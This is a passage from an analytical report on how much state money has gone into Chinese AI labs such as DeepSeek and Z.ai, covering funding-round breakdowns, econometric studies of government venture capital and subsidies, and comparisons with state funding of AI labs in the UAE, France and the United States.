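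The fund supplied 980 million, about 3.2% of the 31 billion that came from outsiders. The usual "2 per cent" is its share of the full 51 billion (1.9%), which includes the founder's own 20 billion.

Liang's 20 billion yuan is also the least certain part of the total. In July DeepSeek's registered capital rose to 16.447 million yuan, and the new capital made up 8.80% of the company. The outside investors' partnership and the national fund together received exactly that share, so Liang appears to have received no new shares, though 20 billion yuan would have bought him another 5.7% at the outsiders' price. He may have used the money to pay for the shares he took in April, or given it to the company without taking new shares.

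The terms of the deal come only from The Information's sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify them, according to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*. Investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages. They gave up voting rights and agreed not to sell for five years unless DeepSeek lists sooner. In return, they receive financial information early and priority in later funding rounds. Only the national AI fund bought its shares directly, kept its voting rights and was exempt from the lock-up. The registry supports the report that the fund bought directly, because it lists the fund as a shareholder of DeepSeek and the other investors only as partners in the partnership.

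### Twenty-seven per cent of the second

DeepSeek raised another 105.5 billion yuan, about $15.8 billion, in the autumn. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reported that state institutions were among the investors, and Zhidongxi's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) relayed the breakdown. State-linked investors supplied 27%, compared with 2% in June. The national AI fund put in another 1 billion.

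The 27% can be tested against the registry. All the new investors except the national AI fund invested through a second partnership, and *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) lists each partner's share of it. If the national fund invested its 1 billion directly, as it did in June, 104.5 billion went through the partnership. Multiplying that sum by each partner's share gives the following amounts.

| State-linked investor | Share of the partnership | Implied sum (billion yuan) |
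|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 7.65% | 8.0 |
| CITIC Securities | 7.65% | 8.0 |
| Fund linked to China Life | 4.78% | 5.0 |
| China Telecom | 2.87% | 3.0 |
| Two vehicles linked to the investment bank CICC | 1.91% | 2.0 |
| Fund linked to the chip maker SMIC | 1.60% | 1.7 |
| National AI fund, outside the partnership | – | 1.0 |
| Total | 26.47% | 28.7 |

The total is 27.2% of 105.5 billion. Most of the sums are whole billions, as one would expect of real investments. The same method gives 10 billion for Tencent and 7.5 billion for Monolith, matching The Information's figures. The registry also contains a sign of the national fund's second investment. New capital made up 17.43% of DeepSeek after the round, but the partnership holds only 17.265%. The remaining 0.16% is worth about 1 billion yuan at the round's price.

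The 27% is well supported as a sum over these investors, but whether all of them belong on the list is a matter of judgement. DeepSeek has reportedly hired CITIC Securities to prepare its listing in Shanghai, so the bank had a commercial reason to invest. Leaving out the vehicles linked to CICC and SMIC, which may manage other people's money, would lower the share to about 24%.

Over both rounds, state-linked investors supplied about 29.7 billion of the 156.5 billion yuan raised, or 19%. Tencent supplied 20 billion, and CATL and its chairman supplied 15 billion. Technology companies together supplied about 42%.

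DeepSeek doubled its fundraising target partway through the second round, partly because chips had become more expensive. During the round, the Chinese price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan, more than five times what the same server costs in most countries. At 19 million yuan each, the state-linked 28.7 billion yuan would buy about 1,500 servers, or 12,000 chips.

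### What the state got for its money

These deals contain no visible subsidy by the test economists apply to share purchases. In the first round, the national AI fund paid roughly the same price per share as Monolith but got a better deal, because its shares also came with votes and the freedom to sell. In the second round, state-linked investors bought into the same partnership as Tencent, apparently at the same price.

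DeepSeek could probably have found the money elsewhere. People close to the deal told 杨 that more investors wanted shares than DeepSeek would accept, and that it vetted them and hardly negotiated. One investor that several fund managers were courting did not pass the vetting. Some others decided to wait after counting taxes and other costs, so demand had limits at that price.

The state's share of the money is much larger than its share of the company. The state-linked partners own 26.47% of a partnership that owns 17.265% of DeepSeek, which gives them about 4.6% of the company. The national AI fund bought about 0.4% in two purchases. Together, the partners and the fund hold only about 5% because investors in both rounds bought small stakes at a very high valuation.

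If the second round followed the terms of the first, only the national fund's 0.4% carries votes. A company that Liang controls manages the partnership, and IT之家's *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) puts his combined holding at about 67.42%. His voting power is greater because he also votes the partners' shares. Some state investors stayed out because their rules forbid investing through such a structure.

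The fund can't decide anything alone with 0.4% of the votes. Under Chinese company law, changes to a limited company's articles or capital need two-thirds of the votes, and Liang controls nearly all of DeepSeek's. The fund could block a decision only if DeepSeek's articles or a side agreement gave it a veto. A tiny holding that comes with a veto or a board seat is called a golden share. Reports on DeepSeek mention the fund's votes and its freedom to sell, but no veto.

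Direct ownership gives the fund some rights that the partnership's members lack. A shareholder in a Chinese limited company may attend its meetings, read the minutes and ask to inspect the accounting books, however few shares it owns. The partners get what Liang agreed to give them, and 杨 reports that investors in the second round received little information about the company. The fund has a legal right to see how DeepSeek spends its money, and officials can learn about problems early. The fund can also sell at any time, although a sale by the state's AI fund would alarm other investors.

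### Z.ai and MiniMax: the listed labs

Z.ai had state shareholders long before DeepSeek did. The Edge Singapore lists Alibaba, Tencent and several local government funds as its backers, and reports that their support helped it win contracts from state-owned enterprises. These customers prefer AI systems built for their own premises to public cloud services. State shareholders may therefore have helped Z.ai more by introducing it to buyers than by providing cash. A young company that depends on a few state-owned customers also has reason to keep officials happy.

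Z.ai's accounts show how much it needs investors. Revenue was 312 million yuan in 2024 and 724 million in 2025, and the adjusted net loss for 2025 was 3.18 billion, mostly because of research and computing costs, according to Caixin Global (2026). Z.ai lost about 4.4 yuan for every yuan of revenue that year. "Adjusted" losses usually leave out items such as changes in the book value of investors' buy-back rights, which can produce very large paper losses without any cash leaving the company. Companies normally count government grants as income, or subtract them from costs, before calculating the loss. The 3.18 billion is therefore what remained after any grants Z.ai recorded that year, and the company had to cover it from other sources.

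Most of the new money came from the stock market. Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a valuation of about $6.7 billion and raised about HK$4.9 billion ($625 million) after costs, enough to cover about 16 months of losses at the 2025 rate. By mid-June investors valued it at $95 billion. It then planned to raise 15 billion yuan in Shanghai, about three and a half times what it raised in Hong Kong, and to spend 12 billion of that on its basic language models, according to Bamboo Works' *Listed less than half a year, Knowledge Atlas seeks A-share return*.

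MiniMax also listed in Hong Kong in the same month, was worth $17.7 billion in mid-June and has considered a Shanghai listing. A market commentary on Stockopedia attributes both labs' early listings to high research costs, price cuts by larger rivals, and a drop in venture capital caused by tension between the US and China. By Wang's account, funds that raise dollars, a source of foreign venture money, fell from almost 14% of Chinese venture fundraising in 2021 to barely 1% by early 2025.

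Public shareholders are less patient investors than a founder's hedge fund. MiniMax's and Z.ai's shares both fell steeply later in 2026, partly because early investors became free to sell. According to Zhidongxi, these falls were one reason DeepSeek raised so much before its own listing.

### Moonshot and the technology groups

Moonshot AI is unlisted and was worth about $30 billion in June 2026. Moonshot and its rival StepFun have each raised hundreds of millions of dollars at a time from state and private Chinese investors, according to Jawa Pos's *Tiongkok Perkuat Kendali Modal Negara atas DeepSeek dan Startup AI* (2026). State investors therefore had some part in Moonshot's growth, but it is unclear how large a part. The record is now clearer for its two main rivals in open-weight models, thanks to Z.ai's accounts and the filings of DeepSeek's investors.

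Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance need state shareholders least because they can pay for AI out of their profits from shopping, games and advertising. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) puts the AI investment of Chinese technology companies at tens of billions of dollars, in addition to state spending, and attributes most of China's progress to innovation at private firms. It also finds that state support has made the industry more competitive, particularly through research, talent, subsidised computing power and help with applications.

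These groups also finance their smaller competitors. Tencent invested in both DeepSeek and Z.ai while developing its own Hunyuan models. A start-up that takes Tencent's money also gets a customer and a cloud supplier, the kind of benefit people often attribute to state investors.

### Counting deals

Deal counts cover the industry more broadly than the records of a few famous companies. According to PitchBook, which sells data on private investments, the number of Chinese AI deals with government-linked investors rose from fewer than 10 a year before 2018 to more than 140 in 2025. Fortune cited this widely repeated figure in May 2026, and the Jawa Pos article took it from Fortune.

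The direction of the trend is plausible, since foreign investors left the market in the same years and state investors took their place. But the count is a weak measure of state money. A city fund's purchase of a small stake in a robotics start-up counts as one deal, and so does a consortium's investment of billions. The count would also rise if the total number of AI deals rose, even if the state's share stayed the same.

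PitchBook's count of about 140 AI deals with state-linked investors in 2025 may also be too low. Wang reports 610 funding rounds in the first nine months of that year among Chinese companies that make robots and other AI with a physical body. If PitchBook's count were right, state-linked investors would have missed most of these rounds, even though Beijing had just named the industry a priority. That is hard to reconcile with the law firm Han Kun's finding that they joined more than half of the mainland-registered deals it handled. PitchBook probably records only some of the small Chinese deals, or classifies many funds financed by the state as private.

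The same article describes the Big Fund as DeepSeek's first outside investor, but the registry entry two months later named the national AI fund. The error is understandable, since the third phase of the Big Fund is one of the AI fund's owners.

The state supplies a much larger share of the money in Chinese venture capital than in the leading labs. *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) reports that state-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the committed capital that the data provider Zerone tracked in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021. Such investors supplied 27% in DeepSeek's second round. The strongest labs can attract Tencent and stock-market investors, while an unknown start-up in a provincial city may have only a state fund to turn to.

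### The House committees' account

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on Chinese AI models. According to its foreword, the labs survive partly because of "support from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders, and subsidized compute", which lets them sustain heavy losses and offer prices that American developers struggle to match.

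The two chairmen, both Republicans, already described Chinese models as a national security risk when they announced the inquiry in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). They now want to ban the models from federal systems and build American alternatives. The companies that gave them documents were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. All three use Chinese models and could explain why, but they had no special knowledge of who finances the models.

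The company records support part of the claim. Z.ai and MiniMax lose a lot of money, state funds own shares in Z.ai and DeepSeek, and state-owned companies joined DeepSeek's second round. But the foreword gives no amounts, which matter because DeepSeek's largest backers were its founder, Tencent and CATL. DeepSeek had no outside shareholders until June 2026, so state investors could not have financed the low prices that shook American markets in January 2025.

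The claim about prices is weaker still. According to Caixin Global, Z.ai and MiniMax both raised their API prices in 2026 because demand was strong and computing power was short. Companies with plenty of subsidised compute would have had less need to raise prices. DeepSeek doubled its fundraising while paying several times the foreign price for chips. Some Chinese labs get cheaper computing power, as RAND also reports, but for DeepSeek at least, the shortage of advanced chips seems to have raised costs by more than any discount could offset.

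Wang's argument about overcapacity gives the committees somewhat better support. If state money caused the price war, it lowered prices at every lab, including those without state shareholders. The subsidy would then reach foreign customers through competition between the labs and would not appear in any single lab's accounts.

### What the records leave out

The most obvious omission from the 2% figure for the first round is indirect holdings. According to 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026), the state-owned Bank of China, Agricultural Bank and ICBC, among others, have a small interest in DeepSeek through the National Green Development Fund, and more than 20 listed companies also have indirect interests.

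The effect could be large in the second round. Funds run by private managers, such as Monolith, IDG Capital and Boyu Capital, hold about a third of the partnership, and the 27% figure counts all their money as private. But state investors generally supply much of the money in Chinese venture funds. If they had supplied half of the money in these funds, the state's share of the round would be about 44%. The true share depends on who invested in each fund, and some of the funds drew heavily on private listed companies. Monolith's 7.5-billion-yuan fund had 13 listed companies among its investors, including the video site Bilibili and the drinks chain Mixue.

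Public research money often goes to a university before a company exists. Four of Z.ai's founders worked on a project from 2018 to 2021 that received 2.94 million yuan, according to The Straits Times' *Z.ai founders worked on research funded by China institute*. Part of the money came from the National Natural Science Foundation of China and the rest from a Beijing institute that Britain's security service, MI5, has linked to China's main spy agency. The total was only about 0.4% of Z.ai's 2025 revenue, but the project trained the founders in work that the company later sold, and the funding would never appear in a list of shareholders.

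Subsidised compute is harder to trace. A lab that rents chips at a discount records the lower price, and its accounts need not show the market price. If a city subsidises the data centre rather than the lab, the lab may not know how much of its discount is public money.

The state can also influence a lab without owning shares in it. In April 2026 China's main economic authority reportedly began requiring strategic AI companies to get approval before accepting American investment, which limits where founders can raise money. Z.ai needs approval from the securities regulator and the exchange for its Shanghai share issue, and DeepSeek will need the same for its own listing. Officials who want a lab to delay a release or use Chinese chips can remind it of a pending application, and the company registry would not record that conversation.

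## Whether state money improves Chinese AI firms: statistical studies

Company records show who invested in a Chinese lab, but not how the lab would have done without the state's money. Economists try to estimate this by comparing many firms that received public money with firms that did not. They have plenty of data on ordinary Chinese companies and small AI firms, but very little on the labs that build frontier models.

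### From 1,863 funds to 9,623 AI firms

In *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) traced state money from guidance funds to the companies that received it. About 73% of the money passed through other funds first, so they matched each fund to shareholder entries in a copy of the company registry and followed ownership down as many as four levels, stopping at companies that make or sell something. This led them from 1,863 government funds through 6,514 intermediate funds to 45,419 firms, which accounted for more than 90% of the money.

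The study identified AI firms by searching for 13 keywords in the business descriptions that all companies file with the registry. The keywords include "machine learning" and "facial recognition", but also "big data", "robotics" and "automation", so a maker of factory equipment can count as an AI firm. The study measured output by the number of software products each firm had registered by 2023, and used firms with private venture investors as a comparison.

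In the study, state funds invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI firms between 2000 and 2023, or about $19 million each. Summaries differ on these totals. SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a brief from a Stanford University research centre, reports that 23% of $912 billion, or about $210 billion, went to 1.4 million AI firms, but both the sum and the number of firms are wrong. The 1.4 million are all the firms in the registry that match a keyword, and state funds invested in fewer than 1% of them.

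Part of the confusion comes from the paper's wording. Its introduction gives $912 billion as the amount the funds "invested", but its data section gives that figure as their total capital. Since $184 billion is 23% of about $800 billion, the 23% is probably a share of the money that the researchers could trace to firms. The other $110 billion or so would then be capital that the funds had not yet invested or that the researchers could not follow. The introduction also uses the larger figure to compare the funds' yearly investment with American spending on all industrial policy, so the comparison probably overstates the Chinese side.

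State funds put a slightly larger share of their money into AI firms than private funds did, 23% compared with 21%.

### Weaker firms and faster growth

The two kinds of fund differ more in where they invest. Private funds cluster in the rich coastal provinces, and some poorer provinces have almost none. State funds are spread more evenly and are most over-represented in poorer provinces, relative to the number of local AI firms. Beraja and colleagues connect this to China's limits on internal migration, because an entrepreneur who cannot easily move to Shenzhen may never meet a private investor.

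State funds also chose firms with weaker records. The table gives the estimated difference in registered software between firms with each kind of investor and AI firms with no venture investor, after adjusting for founding year and province.

| Difference from AI firms without venture investors | State investors | Private investors |
|---|---|---|
| Products before the first investment | +1.1 | +3.1 |
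| Products by 2023 | +7.4 | +17.6 |
| Products by 2023, also adjusting for earlier output and age | +6.3 | +14.4 |
| Growth in products, with the same adjustments (percentage points) | +507 | +380 |

State-backed firms grew faster in percentage terms, but privately backed firms added more than twice as many products. This is largely because state-backed firms started with fewer products. A firm that goes from one product to six grows by 500%, while a firm that goes from four to twenty grows by 400% but adds sixteen products instead of five.

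The growth figures have another weakness. Firms in the sample averaged 0.71 software products before investment, so at least 29% of the 1.45 million firms must have had none, and percentage growth from zero is undefined. Yet the growth calculation leaves out only about 2,300 firms. The researchers must have used some convention to assign growth rates to the rest of the firms that started with none, and the ranking of state and private investors could depend on that convention.

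By simple averages, the two groups grew at almost the same rate. Firms with a state investor went from 5.6 products to 19.5, about 3.5 times as many, and firms with a private investor went from 7.2 to 24.1, about 3.4 times as many. Thousands of firms had both kinds of investor and count in both groups, which makes the groups look more alike than they are. Even so, these averages are a reason not to rely heavily on the finding that state-backed firms grew faster.

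### Selection or effect?

Even a solid difference in growth would not show that the money caused it. Suppose a city fund invests in a start-up because officials know it is about to win the contract for the city's traffic cameras. The start-up then registers several products for the contract, as it would have with a bank loan or a private investor. The study adjusts for the firm's age, province and earlier software, but its data don't include the coming contract.

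The paper contains evidence that funds use this kind of information to choose firms. State funds that invested in their home region chose firms with about as much software as out-of-town state funds did, but by 2023 the home-region firms had about two more products. For private funds, the home-region advantage was about five products. Beraja and colleagues interpret this as skill in spotting promising local firms. If they are right, part of the faster growth comes from the funds choosing better firms, and the study cannot separate that part from the effect of the money.

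Firms also choose their investors. *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (Cheng, Xu and Yang, 2026) cites a field experiment in which firms often resisted state-linked investors because they tend to interfere with management. A strong start-up with several offers can turn the state down, so state funds may end up with weaker firms even when they try to invest in the best.

Registered software is also a poor measure of how good a firm's AI is, because a simple attendance app counts as much as a language model that took months to train. Registrations can help a Chinese company qualify for tax relief, which gives it a reason to register small products separately. Branstetter, Li and Ren, whose subsidy research is discussed below, cite evidence that Chinese firms responded to a similar incentive earlier. When companies could get a tax break by spending enough on research and development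 (R&D), much of the R&D they reported was relabeled from other expenses.

The count also does not show whether anyone kept using the software. According to Wang, roughly 80,000 Chinese AI companies have closed or deregistered in the past two years, a period after the study's data end.

Beraja and colleagues argue that the firms' growth contradicts theories in which officials simply waste the money, but they write that nobody has yet established whether the innovation justifies the investment. *Government as venture capitalists in artificial intelligence* (2025), the peer-reviewed version of their study, presents the same three contrasts between state and private funds. Growth rates and product counts do not measure how much software each dollar produced.

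### Does private money follow?

Of the 9,623 state-backed AI firms, 4,115 also had private venture investors, and the state invested first in about 71% of these. Beraja and colleagues suggest that private investors treat state investment as a sign that a firm fits official plans. If so, state money would attract private investment that would not otherwise have come, an effect called crowding in. But the 71% excludes state-backed firms that never attracted private venture investors, so it does not measure how often private money follows state money.

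A second calculation in the paper avoids that problem by starting from 6,679 AI firms whose first venture investor was the state. Just over half of them later received private venture money. A direct investment by a state fund from the firm's own region raised the chance of this by 21 percentage points, compared with an indirect investment by a fund from elsewhere. The increase was larger for firms with little software (23 points) than for firms with more (14 points), as one would expect if private investors rely on the state's judgement when they have little other information about a firm.

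Another possible explanation is that private investors are reacting to the same good news as officials, who probably invest directly in the firms they know best. About 80% of the state's investments in AI firms were indirect, and private managers often run the intermediate funds. When the state appears to have invested first, a private manager with some public money may have chosen the firm.

Cheng and colleagues provide better evidence of causation, though not specifically for AI. They compare cities that had relied more and less on local subsidies, before and after a 2014 reform restricted those subsidies. The more dependent cities had more to replace. For each extra percentage point in a city's earlier subsidy rate, state venture investment rose by 0.4% after 2014. Private venture investment, patents and patent citations also rose in the more dependent cities. Fewer new firms started,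 but those that did had more registered capital.

This design addresses the problem that state funds choose promising firms, because a city's earlier subsidy rate does not depend on which start-ups later looked promising. But the reform reduced subsidies and increased state venture investment at the same time, so some of the improvement may have come from cutting bad subsidies. Registered capital is also a weak sign of a new firm's quality, since DeepSeek, for example, had very little.

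State money sometimes replaces private money that has left. In *Industrial policy in a new era*, Chen, Gong and Li (2026) found that private investors withdrew from industries hit by American tariffs during the 2018–2019 trade war, while state venture funds kept investing in them. This result is consistent with the other studies because the tariffs gave private investors a new reason to leave. Foreign money has since left Chinese venture capital on a larger scale, so the more recent pattern may be closer to that of the trade war than to that of the years after 2014.

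### Police contracts and data

The state can also help an AI firm by giving it data. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, examined Chinese facial-recognition firms with contracts from police and other public security agencies. The contracts give the firms access to street video, which they can use to train software they also sell to shops and offices.

The researchers separated contracts by the number of high-resolution cameras the local government had already bought. Contracts from places with more cameras than the median gave firms more data. Firms in both groups had won a security contract, so they all had the money, reputation and official contacts that it brings. Over three years, firms with data-rich contracts released about two more commercial products than firms with data-poor ones. They also released more software for government, so government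 work did not crowd out their commercial work.

The two groups had developed at similar rates before the contracts, so it is less likely that the police gave the richest data to the fastest-growing firms. The paper therefore supports a causal claim better than the study of venture funds does. But it also counts registered software, and its result applies to an industry in which the state owns data that companies cannot easily collect. Language models learn mostly from text, so police video of faces would be of little use to them.

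### Subsidies and productivity

*Picking Winners?* (Branstetter, Li and Ren, 2022) studies cash subsidies to Chinese companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, which have had to disclose them since 2007. These subsidies rose from $4 billion in 2007 to $29 billion in 2018. The paper measures success by total factor productivity, the part of a firm's sales that its workers, capital and materials do not explain. If two firms in an industry use the same amounts of all three and one sells 10% more, its productivity is about 10% higher.

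The study found that subsidies tended to go to larger and more profitable but less productive firms. Firms' productivity fell slightly in the two years after a subsidy. Subsidies meant for R&D had no measurable effect on productivity or even on R&D spending. Employment rose in the year of a subsidy and then fell, which may mean that some firms hired temporarily to qualify. Consultants and company managers told the researchers that firms increasingly use brokers, who find them suitable subsidies for a share of the money.

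These data cover only cash subsidies to listed firms outside finance. Branstetter and colleagues call their analysis largely descriptive, since the government may subsidize firms already in trouble. Measuring output by sales also makes a monopoly look productive because it can charge high prices. A peer-reviewed version, *Picking winners?*, followed in the *Journal of Comparative Economics* in 2023.

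Branstetter and colleagues describe two studies of Innofund, a state grant programme for small technology firms, that used different methods and reached different results. One matched firms that had grants with similar firms that didn't, and found that grants led to more patents, new products and exports. The other used the programme's internal records to compare applicants just above and just below the cut-off for a grant. These firms should be almost identical apart from the money, and the study found that grants made no difference to patents, survival or venture funding. The first study's positive result may therefore have come from differences between firms that matching could not remove. The study of AI venture funds makes a comparison closer to matching than to the cut-off method.

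Studies of other industrial policies also find little gain in productivity. *Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?* compares firms targeted by China's 2015 plan for advanced manufacturing with other listed firms, before and after the plan. The targeted firms seem to have received more innovation subsidies, but there was little statistical evidence that they became more productive. SCCEI's *Mapping Two Decades of China’s Industrial Policies*, which summarises work by Fang, Li and Lu (2025), reports lower revenue, profit and productivity for firms in cities that imitate other cities' policies. The rush of local governments into language models and data centres resembles this imitation.

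### What industrial policy costs

*Industrial Policy in China*, an International Monetary Fund working paper by Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao (2025), estimates that cash subsidies, tax benefits, cheap credit and cheap land for favoured industries cost about 4% of GDP a year. China's GDP was about 135 trillion yuan in 2024, so 4% would be about 5.4 trillion yuan, ninety times the size of the National AI Industry Investment Fund. The listed forms of support do not include share purchases by guidance funds, so the estimate seems to leave out the kind of money that Beraja and colleagues traced.

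The IMF economists also used a model of the economy to estimate the effects of policy that moves workers and capital. Subsidies cause favoured firms to produce too much, while trade and regulatory barriers cause others to produce too little. Together, these distortions reduce what China produces with the same workers and capital by about 1.2%. The figure covers all favoured industries, so it doesn't show how AI firms performed. AI firms could gain from subsidies while the economy as a whole loses, because the subsidies draw engineers and capital away from other companies.

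Researchers also dispute how far the new industries depend on subsidies. In June 2026 the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, reported that Chinese firms receive far larger industrial subsidies than firms elsewhere, concentrated in industries such as solar power and semiconductors. *OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China’s Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated* (Jia, 2026) presents a reply from Zhu He and Guo Kai of the China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think tank. They examined more than 5,300 listed companies from 2018 to 2025 and found that emerging industries receive only a minority of government subsidies and do not depend mainly on long-term bank loans. Both findings could be true. For example, an industry with 5% of sales and 20% of subsidies would receive a minority of the money but four times the average rate.

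### Patents and new ideas

Two other studies measure innovation by patents. *Governmental Venture Capital and Startup AI Innovation*, a preprint, covers Chinese start-ups outside the core AI industry that received venture capital between 2010 and 2019. It matches start-ups with state investors to similar ones with private investors and compares how their patenting changed. State-backed start-ups filed significantly more AI patents, though the effect was weaker in regions with more corruption. Because these firms apply AI in other industries, such as manufacturing, the finding is better evidence about the spread of AI than about AI developers. State investors may also encourage firms to file patents because officials like to see them.

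*Innovation Policies and Inventors' Productivity*, by Liu, Moshirian and colleagues, compares AI inventors in 42 countries before and after their governments adopted national AI policies. After adoption, inventors filed more patents whose text differed from that of earlier patents, a sign of riskier work. At first they filed fewer patents overall and received fewer citations than inventors in countries without such policies, but they recovered after about three years. The study covers whole national programmes, so it cannot isolate the effect of public money.

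It also contains a good reason not to judge AI by patents. China's share of the world's AI patents rose from negligible in the early 2000s to a large majority in 2021–2022, but the leading language models of 2022 were American.

### Why the results differ

The clearest disagreement is that state-backed AI firms grew fast while subsidised listed firms became less productive. The periods studied overlap, so timing is unlikely to explain much of the difference. It matters more that the studies measure different outcomes. A company that hires fifty programmers and registers ten new products has grown by one measure, but if the products don't sell, its productivity has fallen. The studies also cover different kinds of firms. A listed company with thousands of workers may receive a subsidy to avoid layoffs, while a fund buys shares in a start-up in the hope of selling them at a profit.

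Beraja and colleagues found that state venture funds favor weaker firms, while Cheng and colleagues, who looked at all industries, found that they favor more mature firms with more registered capital. An established maker of industrial robots fits both descriptions, since it has plenty of capital and little registered software.

None of these studies measures the effect of state money on frontier models. The data on AI venture funds end in 2023, and the subsidy data end in 2018. DeepSeek had no outside investors at that time, so it could at most have appeared in the venture study as a firm without funding. The average state-backed firm in that study received about $19 million over the whole period. At Chinese prices in autumn 2026, that would buy six servers with 48 advanced Nvidia chips, far too few to train a frontier model.

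A direct test would be difficult even with newer data, because China has fewer than ten leading labs, and they differ in founders, parent companies and access to chips as well as in state support. Several received state money only after they had become successful, so a simple comparison would overstate how much the money helped.

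## What other governments fund, and how good the resulting models are

China has too few leading labs for a statistical test of the effect of state funding, so other countries' programmes are the next best comparison. Many governments want models that don't depend on American or Chinese companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that "AI sovereignty" became a central principle of the new national laws and strategies. Governments pursue it by owning developers, supplying them with computing power, buying their products or running contests, and most use more than one of these methods.

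Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index is a rough common measure of the models, but Raschka (2026) warns that its scores can be compared only within one version. Artificial Analysis rebuilt the index as version 5.0 in late October 2026. On its *LLM Leaderboard* of 30 October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 59 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46.

### The state as owner

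The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest towards creating a state-owned AI developer. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), a state university in Abu Dhabi, set up an Institute of Foundation Models in May 2025. That September it released K2 Think with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group. *In recognition of Sheikh Khalifas contribution to advancing science and technology* (2025), the announcement on the president's website, mohamedbinzayed.ae, described K2 Think as the world's most advanced open-source reasoning model. In January 2026 MBZUAI (2026) announced a 70-billion-parameter successor.

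On 3 September 2026 the university launched K2 Horizon, a family of six models with 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters. MBZUAI (2026) described it as the largest fully open release in history, with weights, code, training data and methods. But the notes for the largest model, MBZUAI's *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, list the data and the training code as still to come.

The same notes describe the model as competitive with closed frontier models on agentic tasks, which involve using tools over many steps. It scored 18 on Artificial Analysis's index, less than a third of Gemini's score. MBZUAI also claims that it matches or beats open-weight models up to 2.6 times its size on agentic tasks, but DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, about one and a half times as large, scored 32 on the index. The index covers more than agentic work, and developers choose which tests to report. K2 Horizon does better on speed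 and price. It uses only 23 billion of its parameters for each token, and only one model on the leaderboard ran faster. MBZUAI's launch announcement gives no budget, so the model's results can't be compared with their cost.

Gulf governments and Singapore also invest in American labs. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment company, joined OpenAI's October 2024 funding round, and the sovereign funds of Qatar and Singapore joined Anthropic's in September 2025. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched its own AI company, Humain, in May 2025 to build data centres and Arabic-language models. None of Humain's ALLaM models appears on the leaderboard.

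The French state owns a small part of Mistral, a private company, through its public investment bank, Bpifrance, which joined Mistral's last two large funding rounds. In September 2025 Mistral raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion, with the Dutch machine maker ASML as lead investor (Caisse des Dépôts, *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI*, 2025). A year later it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion (Mistral's announcement in StorageNewsletter, *Mistral Raises €3 Billion to Make Sovereign, Open-Weight AI the Technology Frontier*, 2026). Samsung led that round. The EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund was a co-lead, and Luxembourg joined as a new investor (The French Tech Journal, 2026).

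Private companies led both funding rounds, and investors in the same round normally pay the same price, so the share purchases probably contained little subsidy. Public banks also lend to Mistral. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million from seven banks, including Bpifrance and La Banque Postale. VentureBeat (2026) reports that the loan helps pay for its data centres.

Mistral Large 4 scored 26 on the new index in late October. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* listed the same score in early December, and 5 for the company's earlier Medium 3.5. Large 4 was a point ahead of Meta's Muse Spark Open but behind the best open-weight models from DeepSeek and Z.ai, which had 32 each. By Raschka's breakdown, it scored about 41 out of 100 on office work but only 19 on coding and 13 on science. The €3 billion arrived weeks before the model joined the leaderboard, too late to have paid for much of its training.

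### American stakes, from Intel to OpenAI

The US government also buys shares, though mostly in companies that make chips, mine minerals or supply the armed forces. In the summer 2026 podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Patterson and Mallaby cite their Council on Foreign Relations colleague Jonathan Hillman, who counted 30 announced investments worth $26.7 billion since President Trump returned to office.

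The largest stake is about 10% of the chip maker Intel. The money for it came from the CHIPS Act of 2022, which put roughly $52 billion into American semiconductors, mostly as grants, and added a tax credit worth about $24 billion. In August 2025 the US government converted awards it had not yet paid to Intel into a share purchase. It paid $8.9 billion for 433 million shares, or $20.47 each, when they were trading at almost $25. Because the government paid less than the market price, the purchase gave Intel no subsidy, and the conversion removed the subsidy in the original awards.

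Intel may have gained more from having the government as a shareholder than it lost on the price of the stake. Mallaby cites a New York Times report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phoned technology leaders, including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, and asked them to consider Intel as a supplier. Mallaby writes that the shares have since risen by almost 400%, though other things may have contributed too. Lutnick's calls are a clear case of a state shareholder helping a company without giving it money.

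OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has offered the government a different kind of stake, 5% of the company, and suggested that other AI companies do the same. Altman says he made the offer because Americans should share in AI's gains. Mallaby thinks he wants to reassure investors before a share listing, because a company with government support looks likely to win contracts and survive. Patterson doubts that OpenAI needs a backer, since it can easily raise money elsewhere.

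The American Action Forum, a think tank that opposes government stakes in AI companies, describes two rival plans in *AI: Brought to You by the Feds?* Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-time 50% tax on the leading AI companies, paid in shares. The shares would give the government votes and board seats, which Sanders wants so that officials can block decisions that harm the public. The proceeds could fund payments to citizens. Trump prefers negotiated partnerships in which the government shares the profits. The think tank's main objection is that a government with directors at several competing labs would manage the whole industry and weaken competition within it. It also expects companies to choose AI suppliers for political reasons.

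Either plan would move value from the labs to the state, whereas a Chinese guidance fund puts money into the companies whose shares it buys. An American stake would therefore not finance a model directly, but it could help a lab borrow, win customers or get permits, much as a state fund's involvement may reassure a Chinese lab's other investors. According to the think tank, it would also be the first time the US government took direct stakes in an industry's most dominant firms.

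### The state as supplier of computing power

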